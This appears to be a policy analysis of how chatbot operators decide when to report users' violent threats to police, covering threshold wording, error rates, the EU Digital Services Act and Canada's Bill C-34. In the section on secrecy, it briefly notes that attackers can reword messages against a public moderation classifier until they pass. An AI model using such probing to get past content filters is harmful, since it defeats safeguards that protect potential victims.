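Van Dort's proposal includes expert triage, but companies would send the tip line whatever their algorithms flagged as a serious threat. In the billion-user example, the tip line would receive reports on about a million harmless people and 95 planners. If companies instead forwarded only the cases their own reviewers found credible, the tip line could handle the volume, but the companies would still make the hardest decisions, and a case like Tumbler Ridge might never reach the experts. A law would have to specify whether the duty to report begins when an algorithm flags a case or when a reviewer finds it credible.

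Child abuse material is also easier to sort than threats. A trained analyst can usually confirm an abuse image by looking at it, and software can then recognise copies. Reading an attack plan isn't enough to confirm that it is real, and each conversation is different, so a tip line for threats would need investigators to do work that NCMEC can often do by matching files against a list of digital fingerprints.

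Who makes the report also matters. A pupil who tips off a counsellor about a classmate has often seen how that person behaves and can answer questions, whereas a chatbot operator knows only what the user typed. If the operator also faces a fine for each missed case, its staff may report to protect the company. A former hotline worker told ProPublica that some professionals who called Pennsylvania's hotline after the reform admitted they were reporting because of the higher penalties.

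A legal duty wouldn't necessarily make companies consistent either. In *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022) compared American paediatricians, who must report suspected abuse, with German paediatricians, who have no such duty. They concluded that doctors' inconsistencies influenced reporting more than the law did. A statute about "credible" threats would leave as much to reviewers' judgement as the companies' wording does.

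Evidence from other fields supports the worry that people who expect to be reported will stop talking. *Domestic and Family Violence Affecting Children and Young People*, an Australian review, describes pregnant teenagers who avoided medical care after domestic violence because they feared being reported to child protection. The sociologist Kelley Fong told ProPublica that mothers she interviewed in Rhode Island and Connecticut said they avoided public assistance for the same reason. But the Australian review also describes children who reported their own families and asked to leave.

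Fear of being reported is mostly welcome when it stops people from uploading abuse images, because the platform loses nothing. But someone who stops mentioning violent thoughts to a chatbot may still have them. Chatbot users can also avoid a report more easily than a pregnant teenager can go without a clinic, for example by running an openly available model on their own computer.

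## What do operators tell the public about their thresholds?

People decide what to tell a chatbot partly based on what they expect its operator to do with it, but operators publish only parts of their rules. An operator could disclose the wording of its standard, the score at which it acts, its error rates at that score, how often it intervenes, and what happens to the people concerned. No large operator seems to publish all five for the same intervention, so the examples in this table come from several companies.

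| Kind of disclosure | Current example | What the company leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal standard | OpenAI tells the police about an "imminent and credible risk" to others | How likely the harm has to be |
| Numerical threshold | Bluesky's published rules label self-harm images that score at least 0.96 | How many harmless images score that high |
| Error rate | Meta puts its precision on Facebook at about 91% | What share of harmful posts it misses |
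| Number of interventions | OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in one quarter | How many cases its staff reviewed but did not refer |
| Outcomes | OpenAI linked to two news stories about its referrals | What happened to everyone else it reported |

Even a precise count can mislead readers if it covers only one of the ways conversations reach the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content, 620 for other user data, and 28 emergency requests from January to June 2026. OpenAI announced its 200 referrals separately, in a blog post. If emergency requests continued at the same rate, OpenAI volunteered information to the police that summer about 14 times as often as governments made emergency requests.

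### What "credible" means to different reviewers

Users learn little from a published standard if the people who apply it disagree about what it means. In 1951, an American intelligence report described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write the report, meant about a 65% chance, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean a much lower one. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

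Defining the words helps less than one might expect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a numerical range for each of its phrases, such as more than 90% for "very likely". David Budescu and colleagues (2014) asked people in 24 countries what probabilities sentences from the panel's reports conveyed. Their answers were typically closer to 50% than the official definitions were. The answers came closer to the definitions when the sentences included the numerical ranges.

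"Credible" may be even more ambiguous than "likely", because it can describe either the threat or the person making it. One reviewer may ask whether the user sounds sincere, while another asks whether he could get a gun.

Suppose 1,000 cases reach an operator's investigators, who agree perfectly about the risk in each:

| Chance that the user is dangerous | Cases | Dangerous users among them |
|---|---|---|
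| 2% | 900 | 18 |
| 30% | 60 | 18 |
| 60% | 30 | 18 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 |

A reviewer who takes "credible" to mean at least a 20% chance would refer 100 users to the police, 45 of them dangerous. One who takes it to mean at least an 80% chance would refer only ten, nine of them dangerous. The readings of Kent's colleagues differed by just as much.

If the operator divides the cases between the two reviewers at random, they will refer about 27 dangerous users and 28 harmless ones. If both reviewers used a threshold of 50%, they would still refer about 27 dangerous users but only 13 harmless ones. The inconsistency more than doubles the false alarms because one reviewer reports people at 30% risk while the other ignores people at 60%.

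An operator can check whether its reviewers use different thresholds by giving them the same cases and asking each for a probability as well as a decision. If their probabilities agree but their decisions don't, their thresholds differ. The operator could then write a number into the standard, as the IPCC does, and define "credible" as, say, at least a 10% chance. But reviewers may not be able to tell a 10% risk of murder from a 1% risk, since they rarely learn what happened. Sample cases that the operator has already decided might guide them better.

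### Error rates under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some disclosures that operators elsewhere can choose to withhold. Under Article 15, all but the smallest online intermediaries must report each year on their content moderation. If they use automated tools, they must publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" and describe their safeguards. The largest platforms report twice a year and break the accuracy indicators down by language, which could reveal a filter that works well in English but badly in Maltese.

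The first reports to use the European Commission's common template came out in early 2026. They cover orders from authorities, notices about illegal content, decisions companies made on their own initiative, complaints, and automated moderation. OpenAI used the template for its 2025 report on users in the EU, which covers services including a developer forum and Sora 1, a video generator. We can't infer from an error rate for forum posts how well the company detects an attack plan in a private chat.

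The template puts figures in the same places, but Article 15 doesn't define "accuracy" or "rate of error". The earlier example of 1,000 messages, in which the operator intervened on 64 and 49 of those were harmless, shows how much this matters. All of these could pass for that system's error rate:

| What the operator counts as its error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions among all messages | 54 of 1,000 | 5.4% |
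| Harmless messages among those it acted on | 49 of 64 | 77% |
| Interventions reversed on appeal, if five users appeal and win | 5 of 64 | 8% |
| Harmful messages it missed | 5 of 20 | 25% |

An operator that reports a false-alarm rate of 8% may have a worse detector than one that reports 25%. A rate based on appeals falls if the appeal form is hard to find, though operators may be tempted to use appeals because they already have the figures.

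The mix of content also affects the reported accuracy. Suppose 99% of a platform's removals are spam, and 99.9% of those are correct. The other 1% are threats, and only half of those are correct. The platform can truthfully report that 99.4% of its removals are correct, even though half of its threat removals are wrong. Companies also judge their accuracy against their own rules, so a platform with a vague rule against "disturbing" content may find it easy to classify its removals as correct.

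Article 15 also doesn't require hosting services to count the notifications they make under Article 18. Under that article, a hosting service that suspects a crime threatening somebody's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. Lawyers can dispute whether a chatbot is a hosting service.

### What Canada's Bill C-34 would add

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would require large social media and chatbot companies to publish a digital safety plan. According to the law firm Osler's summary, *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the plan would have to include the company's criteria and processes, "if any", for notifying the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) or another police force about a risk of death or serious bodily harm. It would also have to include statistics on the notifications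 the company made.

The law firm DLA Piper, in *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), reads the provision as requiring companies to publish policies and figures, not to report anyone. Because of the words "if any", a company that never calls the police could apparently comply by stating that it has no criteria. The plan also can't include personal information or anything that would prejudice a criminal investigation.

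The bill applies this duty to content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk. Canada's Supreme Court has held in criminal cases that suspicion requires only a reasonable possibility, not a probability. If the regulator reads the bill the same way, companies would have to disclose how they handle cases well below "imminent and credible".

The disclosure requirement may be narrower than the government's publicity suggests. Canadian Heritage's *Government of Canada introduces legislation* (2026) promises transparency about "reporting thresholds in crisis situations", including when users intend to harm themselves. But the provision on notifying the police concerns harm to another person, so a company might not have to disclose its threshold for notifying the police about a suicidal user.

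The bill would also create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, the commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP. The guidelines could settle some of the disagreement about "credible", for example by including sample cases, but nobody has drafted them. The law professor Michael Geist, who has called for transparency instead of police reporting, supports the bill's basic aim of holding platforms to account. But in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), he counts 50 key decisions that the bill defers, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to the commission.

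In early December, the bill was still before the House of Commons heritage committee. One day of public testimony remained, and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can probably pass the bill, which must then go through the Senate. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition MP who said that, by the government's estimates, the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. If the bill became law in mid-2027, guidance on calling the police might not arrive until mid-2028 or later.

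### Would the fines make companies report too much?

A company that breaks the new rules could face a penalty of up to 3% of its global revenue or 10 million Canadian dollars, whichever is greater. At $40 billion in annual revenue, roughly OpenAI's recent pace, 3% is $1.2 billion. In the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, Luke Neilson argues that penalties this large and ambiguous duties may push companies to report false positives to the police. Neilson is vice president of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, which is campaigning against the bill.

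His argument follows from the expected-cost rule, because fines would make misses more expensive for the company than false alarms. Civil liberties lawyers make a similar argument about deleting posts. Western Standard's *MPs hear digital safety bill could push social media companies to censor* reports testimony by Josh Dehaas of the Canadian Constitutional Foundation, who expects platforms to censor legal speech to avoid fines.

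But the incentive to call the police is weaker than Neilson suggests, because the bill as introduced doesn't penalise a company for not calling. The American fines for not reporting child abuse material are a much more direct incentive. The danger would grow if the commission treated its guidelines as binding, or if courts used them to decide whether a company had been negligent.

Publishing the plans could lead companies to make more reports to the police. DLA Piper warns that the plans could become a roadmap for class actions if the measures they describe prove inadequate. After an attack, a company that had notified the police ten times in a year would look worse than a rival that had notified them 500 times, even if most of the rival's reports were useless. A company might also protect itself by making its written criteria vaguer, which would defeat the purpose of publishing them.

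Neilson's argument is stronger for another duty in the bill. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. Here, the company could be fined for missing such a conversation, so it has a reason to interrupt novelists and people making dark jokes too. The government says the bill wouldn't require services to monitor all harmful content, but a service can't interrupt these conversations without first detecting them.

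The bill has some protections against overreaction. Companies could defend themselves by showing that they took due care, and their safety measures mustn't limit users' expression unreasonably or disproportionately. The second protection would help a user whose conversation the chatbot needlessly cuts off. It would less clearly help a user whom the company lets talk freely and then reports, because that user mainly loses privacy. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's constitutional implications, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill may affect.

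Supporters put more weight on the harm done without rules. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a paediatrician at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, told the committee that companies had introduced chatbots to children with no enforced safety standards, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, cited Tumbler Ridge when he appeared before the committee. He has said he is open to reasonable amendments, according to HeadTopics' *Miller Open to Amending Digital Safety Bill C-34 Amid Censorship Concerns* (2026). One useful amendment would require companies to publish how many of their notifications they know were mistaken, so that a company that reported indiscriminately would also look bad.

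### Secret or public?

The usual argument for secrecy is that people who know the exact threshold can stay just below it. In the earlier invented example, an operator that referred anyone who mentioned two of the three details (target, means and time) would catch 65% of planners. If a fifth of planners read the rule and kept quiet about the details, the operator would catch 52%. Harmless people who fantasise about violence would have no reason to change what they write, so the operator would refer as many of them as before.

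Nobody has published evidence of how many attackers study a chatbot's policies. The users Anthropic is known to have reported made explicit threats, which doesn't suggest they were trying to avoid detection. But Anthropic may have missed users who were more careful.

Some disclosures help attackers more than others. A numerical threshold is most useful to attackers who can see the scores, because they can reword a message until it passes. Developers can test messages this way with OpenAI's free moderation classifier, although OpenAI may use different detectors on ChatGPT. Knowing that a filter misses 20% of attack plans is much less useful, because an attacker still doesn't know which plans get through.

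Exact rules also go out of date. Operators replace their classifiers and users invent new code words, so a threshold of 0.96 may soon flag different content. An operator that has published a precise rule may hesitate to change it for fear of looking inconsistent. It could reduce this problem by dating each version and explaining what changed, as software companies do.

Openness about thresholds lets people foresee what will happen to them. Somebody who wants to tell a chatbot about frightening thoughts can't judge the risk of a police visit from the word "credible". Some people will say nothing because they assume the operator reports everything, while others will assume that nobody reads their messages. The woman in Florida who said she used Claude as a diary may have been in the second group. A clearer rule could reassure the first group and warn the second, though some people in the second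 group would then stop confiding in the chatbot.

Outsiders can also test a public rule. Singh and colleagues could identify Bluesky's near misses because Bluesky had published the scores at which it applies labels. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for its police referrals. Secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment and lawsuits, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is hiding a rule from attackers or from critics.

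The US Internal Revenue Service keeps secret the formula it uses to score tax returns for audit, because people could otherwise adjust their returns to avoid one. But it publishes how many returns it audits and how many of those audits lead to no change, which is roughly its count of false alarms. It also audits a random sample of taxpayers to estimate how much cheating it misses. A chatbot operator could publish similar figures without revealing its criteria, although random sampling would work much less well for attack plans because they are so rare.

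Another compromise is a confidential audit. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report, though they may remove confidential information. An auditor could learn the exact threshold, read a sample of cases on either side of it, check whether reviewers apply the standard consistently, and publish the error rates without the threshold. But an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. Auditors also can't tell the public how many false alarms are worth one prevented attack.

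Bill C-34 would let the commission accredit researchers and order companies to give them data, under conditions that protect confidentiality and personal information. Researchers could then study the people a company decided not to report, who don't appear in counts of notifications. This research would need strict safeguards because the files may contain very private things people have typed.

Operators could also publish rules they no longer use. OpenAI has replaced the criteria it applied to the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, so publishing them would do little to help anyone planning an attack now. Outsiders could then check whether the account fell short of them. OpenAI may be reluctant to publish them while it is being sued over its decision about the account.

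### OpenAI's first Community Safety Report

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI promised in a blog post to publish a Community Safety Report on preventing violence, with the first edition due in early 2027. The post also included the figure of more than 200 referrals (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). The report could appear while Canada's Parliament is still considering Bill C-34, so MPs may be able to compare what OpenAI discloses voluntarily with what the bill would require.

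Readers would learn as little about the threshold from a larger total alone as they did from the rise to 200 referrals a quarter. They would learn more if the report also gave the number of cases at each stage of review. For example, if the report counts 300 referrals in a quarter, OpenAI is referring most of the people its staff consider worrying if investigators examined 400 cases, but only one in 100 if they examined 30,000.

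OpenAI may not know how many of its referrals to the police were right, because the police don't always tell a company what they find. Suppose the police confirm a danger in 60 of 200 cases, find none in 100, and never reply about the other 40. The share of referrals that were right could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. If OpenAI published only the 60 confirmed cases, readers could not tell how many of the other 140 were false alarms and how many had received no reply.
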